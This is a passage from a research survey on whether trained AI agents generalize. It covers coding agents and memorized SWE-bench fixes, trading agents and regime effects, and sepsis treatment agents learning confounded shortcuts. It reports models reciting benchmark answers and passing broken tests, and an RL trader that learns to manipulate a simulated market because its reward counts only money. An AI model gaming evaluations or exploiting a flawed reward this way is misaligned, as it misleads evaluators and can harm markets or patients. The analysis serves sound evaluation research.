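| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 46 → 100 |
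| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | not tested | 51 → 92 |

The researchers tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization, so its larger drop is not comparable with the others. For the other three models, renaming had the largest effect. Reordering the code lowered their scores by 0.8 to 3.4 points, and rewriting it lowered them by 1.2 to 2.8. Paraphrasing the issue made no difference to the two GPT models and lowered DeepSeek's score by 2 points.

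In the two models whose behaviour the researchers analysed in detail, more than 80% of the extra actions were exploration: moving between folders, searching, reading, and running small probes. In one Django issue, a method overwrites the user's own version. With the original names, the agent searched for a familiar phrase and found the faulty file almost at once. With the new names, it needed 217 actions instead of 37 but submitted the same patch. It could still fix the bug but no longer knew where to look. DeepSeek, which explored the most, lost the fewest points.

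### Familiarity or added difficulty

Names help people understand code too. `QuerySet` gives a reader a rough idea of what the class does, whereas `LedgerSuite` is misleading. Renaming could therefore lower the score of even an agent that had never come across Django.

To check this, Chen and colleagues applied all four changes to 110 issues that arose after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them, or 19 issues, both with and without the changes. This allows the same difference-in-differences calculation as before, with disguising the repository in place of training:

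$$(46.8 - 35.6) - (17.3 - 17.3) = 11.2 \text{ points}$$

If the changes made every task harder, the model should have done worse on the new issues too. It did need 8% more actions and 22% more input text for them, but on SWE-bench Verified the increases were 76% and 255%. This is good evidence that the model had benefited from familiarity with the older tasks.

The model solved only 19 of the new issues, which weakens the evidence. On SWE-bench Verified it lost about 24% of its successes. The same proportion of 19 is only four or five issues, a drop that chance could hide. Only one model was tested this way, and DeepSeek would have been a better choice because it solves many more tasks. A new issue can also come from an old project. The researchers noticed that costs rose more in popular, long-standing projects, so part of the familiarity may be with the codebase rather than the particular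 fix.

This familiarity is useful to an agent that maintains Django, but a high score that depends on it is misleading if the agent has to work on a company's private software.

The experiment also did not compare any model before and after reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show what that training contributed. A model could have learned these names from public code alone. Running a base model and its trained version on both the original and the disguised repositories would show the effect of training. If training raised the score by 15 points on the originals and by 5 on the disguised versions, about 10 points of the gain would depend on familiar presentation. Researchers would still need new issues to check that the disguise had not simply made the tasks harder to learn from.

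### What models remember about the benchmark

Before altering the repositories, Chen and colleagues tested what the models had already memorized. They gave each model a task's identification number and fragments of the issue, but no access to the code, and people judged whether its replies contained details that could only have come from memorization. Every model showed clear signs of memorization on more than 65% of the tasks and reproduced parts of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%.

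OpenAI found similar signs when it had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. Gemini recited one fix with the correct line numbers after receiving only the task's identification number. OpenAI did not report the share of tasks affected, so its examples show that models can recall the answers but not how often they do.

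OpenAI also cited faulty tests when it abandoned the benchmark in February 2026. It reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails, even though that name does not appear in the issue.

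Tests like this favor agents that remember the original patch, because they know which name to use. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning referred to Django adding this parameter around version 4.1.

Remembering which file to edit is a weaker form of recall. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Liang and colleagues that models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, compared with up to 53% for files from elsewhere. The 53% figure suggests that much of this ability is not specific to the benchmark, though the two sets of files may also differ in difficulty.

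In a small experiment of his own, Song had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt nine tasks five times each. On two Django tasks it wrote the same patch every time, in about five seconds and without seeing the repository, and all of these patches passed the tests. On a third task it kept giving nearly the same wrong patch. Its answers to the other six varied. For one of those six, OpenAI had extracted the original code from the previous version, Opus 4.5, so evidence of recall in one model does not automatically apply to its successor.

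### Copying in larger tasks

Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, asked agents to build 186 whole projects from written specifications, starting with an empty folder and no internet access. Each project has a public original that a model may have seen. To look for copying, the researchers split the code into tokens, which are roughly words and symbols, and collected every run of 12 consecutive tokens. If $G_{12}$ is the collection from the agent's code and $R_{12}$ the collection from the original, the overlap is

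$$\text{containment} = \frac{|G_{12} \cap R_{12}|}{|G_{12}|}$$

Claude Fable 5's overlap exceeded 50% on 30 projects and 75% on 13 of those, with a maximum of 98.4%. Claude Opus 5 exceeded 50% on 25 projects and Opus 4.8 on 24. Eight of the 13 models never reached 50%. All the models were given the same specifications, so the specifications alone can't explain such high overlap.

Copying did not reliably produce a working project. The three models' success rates were 0.6 points lower, 9.6 points higher and 5.3 points higher on the high-overlap projects than on their other projects, and with so few projects even the largest difference could be due to chance. The researchers had written new tests and specifications, so an agent could reproduce much of the original code and still miss a requirement.

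In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence of verbatim recall in tasks that involve reorganizing code or writing tests. For each successful patch, they divided the number of lines it shared with the reference patch by the number of distinct lines in the two patches combined. The average for reorganizing tasks was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4, and the average for test writing was between 0.08 and 0.11 for the models they examined.

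The researchers acknowledge that this does not rule out memorization. An average of 0.51 could include a few exact copies, and the study has no baseline from patches that two programmers wrote independently. The measure would also miss an agent that remembers which files to change but writes its own code.

The results of these two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Opus 4.6 showed little copying in E2E-SWE either, with a maximum overlap of 33%, and the heavy copying came mostly from newer Claude models. But Opus 4.6 also reproduced two Django fixes for Song, so little copying on one benchmark is not good evidence that a model won't copy on another.

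### New issues, private code and strange languages

Testing a model on issues that arose after its release ensures that it did not memorize their fixes during training, but the next model may have. Private code stays useful for longer because later models are less likely to have trained on it. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) contains 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Eleven of the projects are public, 12 are in an unreleased set, and 18 belong to start-ups that have not published their code. A model that does much worse on the private projects may have relied on familiarity with the public ones, or the private projects may be harder. Applying the same renaming to both would help separate these explanations.

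In February 2026, OpenAI recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer signs of contamination and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. Frontier models' scores on that part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

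The best model failed only about 20% of all tasks, so if 30% are broken, it must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark. Some of these tasks have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered a missing requirement.

Agents can use even less of what they know when the programming language is unfamiliar. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six agents short exercises, such as sorting numbers, in four deliberately odd languages. One of the languages, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, each a single symbol. Earlier tests had shown that models could solve nearly all the same exercises in Python or JavaScript, so the main difficulty was the language. The agents could run their programs any number of times and had three submissions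 per exercise.

On SWE-bench Verified, the six agents' scores were within 6.6 points of each other. In the esoteric programming languages, their averages ranged from 11.3% for Kimi K2.5 to 99.7% for GPT-5.4 on a high reasoning setting. The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly. When the researchers forbade this, the number of Brainfuck exercises solved, out of 80, fell from 64 to 27 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4.

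The researchers then tried to pass the method on to weaker agents.

| Agent | Brainfuck exercises solved | With written advice | With advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The helper code contained general tools for generating programs and no solved exercises. It greatly improved the scores of two agents, much as harness rehearsal did in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. These two agents had scored low mainly because they lacked a workable way to write in the language. The six agents differ in size, training and harness, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning on any of them.

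### Measuring the effect of reinforcement learning

Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) isolated that effect in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*. They first trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to imitate successful attempts at repository tasks in four harnesses. They then trained copies of this model further with reinforcement learning and compared them with the imitation-trained model on SWE-bench Verified. The training and test tasks did not overlap. They tested the models in the four training harnesses and in a fifth, minimal harness held out from training.

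Two of the copies were trained on the same 5,543 recorded attempts and differed only in how the researchers calculated the advantages. One method compared each attempt with others at the same task in the same harness. The other pooled the attempts from all four harnesses. If every attempt at a task succeeds in one harness and fails in another, the first method gives them all an advantage of zero, while pooling gives the successes a higher advantage than the failures. Pooling therefore uses more of the data, but it may reinforce habits that only suit the easier harness.

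| Comparison group | Gain in training harnesses (points) | Gain in held-out harness (points, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Same harness | +0.48 | −0.03 (−0.64 to +0.59) |
| All four harnesses | +0.77 | +0.13 (−0.65 to +0.92) |

The imitator solved only 5.7% of tasks in the training harnesses and 4.4% in the held-out one, so these are small gains on a low base. The pooled version's transfer ratio is about 0.17, but the interval for its held-out gain ranges from a loss to a gain larger than the one in training, so the experiment does not show whether the improvement transferred. The training improvement is itself uncertain, because the interval for the 0.77-point gain includes zero after a correction for multiple comparisons.

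The choice of harness mattered far more than the training. Averaged over all versions of the model, success ranged from 2.1% in the Aider harness to 9.3% in OpenHands. The researchers also compared how often the agents took actions such as searching, editing and running tests. By their measure, switching harness changed this mix at least 59 times as much as reinforcement learning did within a harness.

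The model's behaviour hardly changed, so it had little chance to acquire either a general skill or a shortcut. It may have changed so little because it learned from recordings instead of its own latest attempts, although collecting new recordings halfway through did not clearly help. All the test tasks were new, so the study did not measure improvement on the training tasks and cannot show how much of any improvement was lost on unfamiliar code.

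*HarnessBandit* (2026) reports some improvement on general computer tasks. Its 2-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO through six harnesses, and a scheduling method favoured those where the model was learning well and the learning seemed likely to help elsewhere. On new tasks in a new harness, the trained model scored higher on average than the base model and solved more tasks at least once in three attempts. It did not become more dependable there, since the share of tasks it solved all three times stayed at 26.7%.

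Some developers now vary the harness on purpose. Le and colleagues trained *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) through many small harnesses with interchangeable parts because they expected a single harness to tie the model's strategies to that harness's details. The precaution is plausible, but they did not train a matching model through one harness, so their results do not show whether the variety helped.

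## Trading agents and unfamiliar markets

Researchers can rename everything in a codebase and run the same task again, but they cannot rerun 2025 with different prices. Many things change from one market period to the next, and returns are so noisy that it is hard to judge a trader's skill from several months of trading.

### What a market regime is

A market regime is a period or place in which prices behave similarly and traders face the same rules. Regimes can differ in trend, volatility (how much prices move), policy (such as interest rates and tariffs), and trading rules. In mainland China, for example, traders cannot sell a share on the day they buy it, and most shares cannot rise or fall by more than about 10% in a day. An agent that learned to buy in the morning and sell in the afternoon could not use that strategy there.

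Researchers often label regimes with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the market is always in one of a few unobserved states and estimates which one from the data. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) used three states for the US market and named them by their average returns. Half the days were "bull", 38% "sideways" and 12% "bear".

These labels can leak information about the future. Let $z_t$ be the state on day $t$, $x_{1:t}$ the data up to that day, and $x_{1:T}$ the data for the whole period. The model can produce two probabilities:

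$$\text{filtered: } P(z_t \mid x_{1:t}) \qquad\qquad \text{smoothed: } P(z_t \mid x_{1:T})$$

Suppose a market is either calm or turbulent and has a 95% chance of staying in the same state from one day to the next. Prices move sharply on 5% of calm days and 40% of turbulent days. If the chance of turbulence was 10% this morning and prices then move sharply, the filtered probability rises to 47%. If they move sharply again tomorrow, the smoothed probability for today becomes 83%. An agent that receives the 83% today therefore has information about tomorrow's prices.

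Lee (2026) points out in *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting* that using filtered probabilities is not enough if the model's parameters are estimated from the whole period. The definition of "turbulent" would then already reflect later crises. *Anchored Identification of Market Regimes for Dynamic Asset Allocation* (2026) avoids this by refitting its models every month on earlier data only.

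Smoothed labels are fine for describing results afterwards, as *ASRI* (2026) does in its study of risk in cryptocurrency markets. But if a researcher picks a "bear market" because prices fell, holding shares is guaranteed to have lost money in it. Researchers can use such a period to expose an agent that always holds shares, but not to predict how the agent will do next year.

### Changes of time, asset, country and simulator

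Testing an agent on a later period is the most common transfer test in trading. The assets and rules usually stay the same, but trend, volatility and policy may all change together, so a loss is hard to attribute to any one of them.

Testing an agent on a different asset, such as cryptocurrency instead of shares, can keep the dates the same but change how prices respond to news. Testing it in a different country may also change the trading rules, but this provides less independent evidence than it seems to, because stock markets in different countries often move together. Lee lists this as a limitation of a forecasting study that covered four regions.

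Simulators allow more control. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025) tested agents that quote prices to buyers and sellers, first in a market with fixed settings and then in one with an adversary. One agent performed reasonably well against the adversary even though it had never trained against one.

In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a language model trained by reinforcement learning bargained with simulated buyers. In the kind of market it had trained in, its average reward was 0.028 higher than the best competing model's, and its lead was larger in all six unfamiliar markets. This is encouraging, but the lead could have grown because the other models performed poorly there, and it does not measure the agent's improvement over its own base model.

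### How an agent can profit without skill

The simplest shortcut is to hold shares while the market rises. If $w_t$ is the share of its money that an agent has invested on day $t$ and $r_t$ is the market's return, its average profit before costs is

$$\overline{w_t r_t} = \bar w\,\bar r + \mathrm{Cov}(w_t, r_t)$$

The first term is the profit from average exposure to the market, and the covariance is the profit from investing more on days when prices rise. If an agent is 80% invested on average and the market gains 15% in a year, exposure alone contributes about 12 points. An agent that made 13% would therefore have gained only about one point from its timing. For an agent that picks individual shares, the calculation must also account for which shares it held.

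An agent can also exploit a flaw in its simulator. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) trained an agent in a simulated market where its trades moved the price, but large trades moved it proportionally less than small ones. The agent learned to make money by buying and then selling the same shares.

Suppose a trade moves the price by the square root of the number of shares, and each share trades at the average of the prices before and after. Starting at 100, four separate purchases of one share cost 100.5, 101.5, 102.5 and 103.5, or 408 in total, and raise the price to 104. Selling all four at once lowers the price by only 2, so the trader gets 103 for each, or 412 in total, a profit of 4. If price changes were proportional to trade size, the sale would also bring in 408, leaving no profit.

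If real prices do not respond in this way, the strategy is a shortcut that will fail outside the simulator. If they do, the profit may be real, but the agent has learned to manipulate the market, and the fault is in the reward, which measures only money.

Language models may take another shortcut by relying on memorized price movements. A model tested on 2024 market data may pick that year's best-performing companies only because its training data included reports about them.

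### How long a test needs to be

The usual measure of trading performance is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. If $\mu$ is the average annual excess return and $\sigma$ the annual volatility, the ratio is $\mu/\sigma$. Over $T$ years, the average return has a standard error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. Dividing by $\sigma$ gives

$$\text{SE}(\text{annual Sharpe ratio}) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}$$

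Distinguishing a ratio of 1, which is very good, from 0 at two standard errors requires $2/\sqrt{T}$ to be no more than 1, so the test must last about four years. Even then, an agent with a true ratio of 1 would pass only about half the time, because its measured ratio is as likely to fall below 1 as above it. An 80% chance of passing requires about eight years. Recording returns every minute instead of every day barely helps, because the uncertainty about the average return depends on how many years the data cover.

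Comparing two market regimes takes even longer. Detecting a fall in the annualized Sharpe ratio from 1 in one regime to 0 in the other, at two standard errors, requires about eight years of data from each, and few regimes last that long.

These figures assume that returns on different days are independent. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, found that correlation between successive monthly returns can inflate a hedge fund's annual Sharpe ratio by up to 65%. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference*, say that conclusions drawn from Sharpe ratios are still routinely flawed. They describe five common errors, including reporting a ratio without its statistical significance.

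### Correcting for the strategies that failed

A developer who tries many strategies and reports the best one will usually report a lucky one. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) corrects for this with the deflated Sharpe ratio, a method published by Bailey and López de Prado in 2014. It first estimates the ratio that the best of $N$ independent strategies would reach if none had any skill. In annual terms this is approximately

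$$SR_0 \approx \frac{0.423\,q(1/N) + 0.577\,q(1/eN)}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $e \approx 2.718$ and $q(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above average that a normally distributed value exceeds with probability $p$. The method then calculates how confident we can be that the chosen strategy's true ratio is above $SR_0$, allowing for returns with unusually many extreme values.

| Strategies tried | Best ratio expected by luck, half a year | Best ratio expected by luck, four years |
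|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 545 | 4.4 | 1.5 |

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* recorded 545 trials and had 139 days of test data, so a strategy needed a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4.2 per year, to match the best result expected from luck alone. None of its strategies came close. Counting every trial as independent makes the correction for multiple trials too severe, because variants of one strategy tend to succeed and fail together. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) therefore uses an estimate of the effective number of independent trials.

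Published studies of language-model traders have largely ignored the problem. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 papers and found none that corrected for the number of configurations tried. In one system, FinMem, the risk setting was chosen because it had the highest return in the test period. Of ten papers with real prices and clear dates, eight had no continuous test lasting a year, so the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio was above 1.

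Rerunning a trading agent with a different random seed does not test it on a new market history, since every run faces the same prices. Xu and colleagues give the example of four prompts and three memory settings, with each combination run five times. This produces 60 runs but only 12 configurations, all tested on one market history. A developer who reports the best single run has chosen from more than 12 candidates.

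In their review, Xu and colleagues also checked whether studies reported separate results for at least two defined market periods. They put the number at four in the text but six in the summary table, which includes two studies that they describe in the text as falling short. They chose the papers by hand, so the counts do not describe the whole field. A broader survey, *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), found that 47 of 80 trading systems reported explicit transaction costs. Xu and colleagues found no paper that met their stricter standard, which requires a commission and at least one other trading cost. They cite a reproduction of one system whose Sharpe ratio fell from 0.43 to 0.22 once costs were included.

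### News signals before and after a shock

Yang (2026), in *When Valid Signals Fail*, used the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO to train a trading agent on 2023 and 2024 data for 20 large US companies and an index fund. A language model converted each day's news and company filings into numbers, such as a score for how positive the news was. The language model was frozen, so only the trading agent learned from reward.

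Yang then tested four versions, each with five random seeds. The first half of 2025 (120 trading days) included a shock from new tariffs, and the second half was calmer. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the Sharpe ratio across seeds.

| Information besides the portfolio | Shock period | Calm period |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | 0.01 ± 0.62 | 0.81 ± 0.33 |
| Prices and news | −0.41 ± 0.69 | 1.00 ± 0.85 |
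| Prices and economic indicators | −0.01 ± 0.36 | 1.10 ± 0.70 |
| All three | −0.27 ± 0.28 | 1.04 ± 0.42 |

News lowered the average ratio by 0.42 in the shock and raised it by 0.19 in the calm period. Yang concludes that the news signals were valid but became noise when the market changed. The pattern would fit a trading agent that had learned to rely on news in a way that worked only in calm markets.

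The evidence for this is weak. None of the differences in the shock period was statistically significant, and Yang puts the chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 at less than 50%. If the seeds are treated as independent, the 0.61-point swing between the two periods is only about one standard error, and that standard error doesn't include market luck. Over 120 days, a single ratio has a standard error of about 1.4. Some of this error cancels when two traders face the same prices, but even if their returns had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.65.

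The shock period was also not fully held out. Yang used it to decide how long to train, and tuned the language model's prompt on data from January 2025. The tuned prompt's signals were positively related to later returns in January but slightly negatively related in February, the only month of new data on which Yang checked it. The abstract reports a correlation above 0.15 on held-out data, but the values above 0.15 in the results come from the training years and are ratios of the average correlation to its daily variation. The average correlations were 0.04 or less. The signals may have had little value in 2025 even before the shock.

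Hindsight in the language model's scores could explain this. The model dates from 2025, so its training data probably covered many events of 2023 and 2024. If its scores for those years reflected some of that knowledge, the trader would learn to rely on them too much.

The check on trading costs also conflicts with the other results. In that check, one seed of the version with all three kinds of information has a ratio of 0.67, but the five seeds average −0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.28. That would put 0.67 more than three standard deviations from the average, and no value in a set of five can be more than two away, so the two results cannot come from the same five runs.

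In the calm period, holding an index fund had a higher Sharpe ratio (1.76) than any version of the trader. Three of the four versions earned more than the fund but took more risk. To test whether the trader relied on the news, Yang could shuffle the news scores between days and run the same trained agent again. If shuffling improved its results in the shock and worsened them in the calm period, the case would be much stronger.

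### Hiding company names and dates

Memory is easier to study in language models that trade directly. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, prompted existing models, without training them for the task, to trade shares in the 300 companies of a leading Chinese index. The models saw only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them.

The researchers could hide the company names, the dates, both or neither. They replaced a company's name with a label like "asset_0006" and a date with a day number, but left the price data unchanged. To test how well this hid the originals, they asked ten models to identify the company and date in 200 examples. The best model included the right company among five guesses 10.2% of the time, and no model got both the company and the approximate date right more than 1.5% of the time.

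The main model, Step-3.5-Flash, ran in ten windows of about 43 trading days each. Only the last window, from February 2 to April 10, 2026, came entirely after its training data ended. The windows included a 24% rise and a 6.5% fall in the index, but several overlap, so they provide less evidence than ten separate periods would.

Masking changed the reasons the model gave. With names visible, it called one company a "liquor leader" and mentioned another's jump on a particular day in October, though neither detail was in the data it was given. With names and dates hidden, it wrote about recent returns and volatility. When it received only a list of companies and no prices, it still traded if the names were real, losing 0.16%, but kept its money in cash if they were masked.

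The effect on profit was less clear. When Step-3.5-Flash could look up market data, its median return was −2.11% with names and dates and −1.83% without them. Three other models did slightly worse without them.

| Model | Median return, names and dates shown | Median return, both hidden | Annual turnover, shown → hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.15% | −1.43% | 26.7 → 29.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | −2.97% | −4.07% | 31.3 → 33.7 |
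| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.40% | −1.44% | 21.4 → 73.5 |

Losing access to remembered prices or to legitimate knowledge, such as which industry a company belongs to, could explain these declines. For Claude Opus 4.7, a simpler explanation is that it traded much more. Its extra trades over 43 days totaled almost nine times the value of the portfolio. At the simulator's average charge of 0.1%, they would cost about 0.9 points, which is most of the 1.04-point drop.

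A better test of memory would compare the effect of masking in windows before and after the end of a model's training data. If masking stops the model from using remembered prices, it should lower returns in the earlier windows and make no difference in the later ones. This test would need several later windows, and Step-3.5-Flash has only one.

Zhu and colleagues also ran ten masked models from January 2024 to April 2026. Five beat the index, which rose 36.9%. The researchers divided each model's return into what came from the market as a whole, from types of share that did well, such as those that had recently risen, and from choosing particular companies. For Qwen3.6-Plus, the average return of about 70% consisted of 42 points from the market, 29 from types of share and −0.7 from choosing companies. Only Claude Opus 4.7 gained from choosing companies, by 0.2 points.

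This is good evidence that most of the profit did not come from picking companies. The models may still have had some skill, because choosing the right type of share at the right time could also be a skill. The highest Sharpe ratio was 1.15, with a standard error of about 0.7, so 548 trading days were too few to tell whether the models had skill.

### From shares to prediction markets

A live test avoids the memory problem because the prices do not yet exist when the model trades. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) gave 21 prompted language models simulated money for 50 trading days, from August 18 to October 24, 2025. Each model traded 15 US stocks and, separately, ten contracts on Polymarket, where people bet on events such as a recession or a ceasefire.

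Models that did well trading shares did not tend to do well on Polymarket. The correlation between their Sharpe ratios in the two markets was close to zero. GPT-4.1 had the highest return on shares, 6.3%, but lost 33.7% on Polymarket. Yu and colleagues conclude that trading performance in one market does not generalize to the other.

The test was probably too short to establish this. Over 50 days, the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is about 2.2. If skill accounts for a fifth of the variation between models in each market, and independent luck for the rest, the correlation between markets would be only about 0.2 even if skill carried over perfectly. With 21 models, the standard error of a correlation is also about 0.2, so a result near zero would not be surprising.

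All 21 models made money on shares, which suggests that much of the profit came from a rising market. Yu and colleagues found further support for this when they recalculated the returns as if each model had acted several days late. If the models were timing their trades well, a two-day delay should have reduced the average return on shares, but it did not. On Polymarket, delays lowered returns by about 2 points. The simulation left out trading fees, so real returns would have been lower in both markets.

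These models were not trained in either market as part of the study, so a poor result on Polymarket cannot show that trading shares had taught them a shortcut.

### When the best policy changes with the market

The most serious objection to all such tests is that the right way to trade may differ in the new market, so an agent can lose money there even though it learned exactly what it should have in training.

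Macrì, Jaimungal and Lillo (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal trading with partial information*, used reinforcement learning to train agents in a simulated market. The price in this market is always drawn towards a hidden level of 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1, which changes from time to time. A price of 0.95 therefore tends to rise if the level is 1.0 and fall if it is 0.9. All the agents received the price and their own holdings as inputs, but their other inputs differed.

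| Additional information | Average reward over 500 episodes |
|---|---|
| The true level | 110.17 |
| Estimated probability of each level | 25.65 |
| Summary of past prices, learned along with the trading policy | 15.70 |
| Forecast of the next price | 8.69 |
| None | 8.82 |

The agent with access to the level learned a separate policy for each level. An agent trained only at a level of 1.0 would correctly learn to buy at 0.95. The same rule would lose money at a level of 0.9, even though the agent had not relied on an irrelevant cue. Irpan and Song's requirement that one policy be best in every test can hold only if the agent can find out which level applies.

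An agent that has to infer the level from past prices should not be expected to earn 110. The estimated probabilities were close to the best possible estimates, so much of the gap between 25.65 and 110.17 probably reflects information that past prices do not contain. When the price's volatility and the speed of its return to its level also changed at random, the average reward of the agent that used estimated probabilities fell to 4.52.

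It is fairer to compare the original agent with one trained in the new market and given the same information. If the new agent also does badly, the market is hard to trade. If it does well, the original agent either relied on a shortcut or never learned to recognize a change of regime. The original agent's trades could help show which explanation is right. An agent that keeps buying at 0.95 long after the price has settled around 0.9 is not responding to the evidence, whereas one that loses money at first and then adjusts has learned something more general.

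Macrì and colleagues tested their agents on the same three levels used in training, so they did not measure transfer. Their simulator could be used to measure it by training agents at 0.9 and 1.1, then testing them at 1.0. Researchers could also plant a cue, such as an irrelevant number that matches the level only in training. They cannot control real markets in this way. Nobody knows the best achievable reward in a real market, and a new regime may end before there is enough data to train a second agent for comparison.

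## Treatment agents and unfamiliar hospitals

An untrained agent can't safely practise on patients, so researchers usually train treatment agents on records of what doctors did, a method called offline reinforcement learning. These records show how patients fared under the treatment their doctors chose, but not how they would have fared under another. Researchers therefore have to estimate how well the agent would have done, even at the hospital that supplied its training data.

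### Learning from records

Much of this work concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure can fall dangerously low, and doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much of either can harm the patient, and experts disagree about the best doses.

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, introduced the best-known agent of this kind. The AI Clinician learned from 17,083 admissions to intensive care at one US teaching hospital, in five steps:

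1. Divide up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour periods, each described by 48 variables such as vital signs and laboratory results.
2. Group similar periods into a limited number of patient states.
3. Sort the doses of fluids and vasopressors into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions.
4. Count how often each action in each state led to each later state.
5. Assign a reward of +100 for surviving 90 days and −100 for dying, then calculate which action in each state has the highest expected reward.

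The result is a table with one recommended pair of doses for each state. The recommendations are only as reliable as the assumption that patients in the same state are alike in every way that affects both their treatment and their outcomes.

### How treatment can look harmful

Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients. Suppose one state contains 100 mildly ill and 100 severely ill patients, the records do not distinguish them, and more treatment lowers the death rate in both groups.

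| Patients | Little treatment | More treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 8 of 80 died (10%) | 1 of 20 died (5%) |
| Severely ill | 12 of 20 died (60%) | 32 of 80 died (40%) |
| All | 20 of 100 died (20%) | 33 of 100 died (33%) |

An agent that sees only the bottom row will learn the shortcut of giving little treatment to everyone. Withholding treatment correlates with survival in the records because doctors withheld it mostly from patients who would probably have survived anyway. That correlation would disappear once the agent chose the doses.

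Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) documented this bias in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*. They trained an agent on 21,189 intensive-care stays from the database that the AI Clinician used. By the agent's estimates, 69.9% of the doctors' decisions were worse than its own, with 99% confidence. But the same calculation showed no significant difference between the doctors' practice and a policy of giving every patient no vasopressors and almost no fluid. Taken literally, this would mean that intensive care units could stop treating low blood pressure without more patients dying.

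The researchers trace the bias to states that mix patients in septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, with patients who are not in shock. To reduce it, they give more weight to the measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome before grouping patients into states. After this change, patients with and without shock who shared a state had received more similar vasopressor doses. The change helps, but Liu and colleagues used it and still found that no treatment scored as well as the doctors did. Grouping also cannot use unrecorded information. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, gives the example of a clinician's overall impression of a patient.

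A poorly chosen reward can add to the problem. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent whose reward penalized high organ-failure scores. The agent recommended less aggressive treatment for the most severe cases. Its records contained many severely ill patients who still had high scores after intensive treatment, but none who went untreated, so it could not learn that leaving such patients untreated would be worse.

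### Hospital cues in X-rays

Image classifiers had already shown how easily a system can learn patterns specific to a hospital. In a 2018 study, Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia detector that could recognize where an X-ray came from. The training images came from Mount Sinai in New York, where 34% showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. The detector's AUC was 0.931 on new images from these two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. (AUC is the chance of ranking a random image with the disease above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.)

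To find the cue, Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify where an X-ray was taken, which it did almost perfectly. They calculated that ranking the images for pneumonia by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found a similar fault in COVID-19 detectors in 2021. In the training data, images of infected and uninfected patients came from different sources. The detectors did very well on new images from those sources and much worse on images from other hospitals. Maps of the influential pixels highlighted text markers at the edges of the X-rays and the position of the patients' shoulders. A second network, used to alter images until they resembled the other class, changed some of the same features.

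These tests had an advantage over tests of treatment agents because every X-ray from the new hospital came with a diagnosis to compare with the classifier's answer.

### Estimating results without treating anyone

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a policy would perform using data from a different policy, here the doctors' own. The most common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the agent would. If $\pi_e$ is the agent's policy, $\pi_b$ the doctors' policy and $G_i$ the total reward for patient $i$, the weighted version is

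$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

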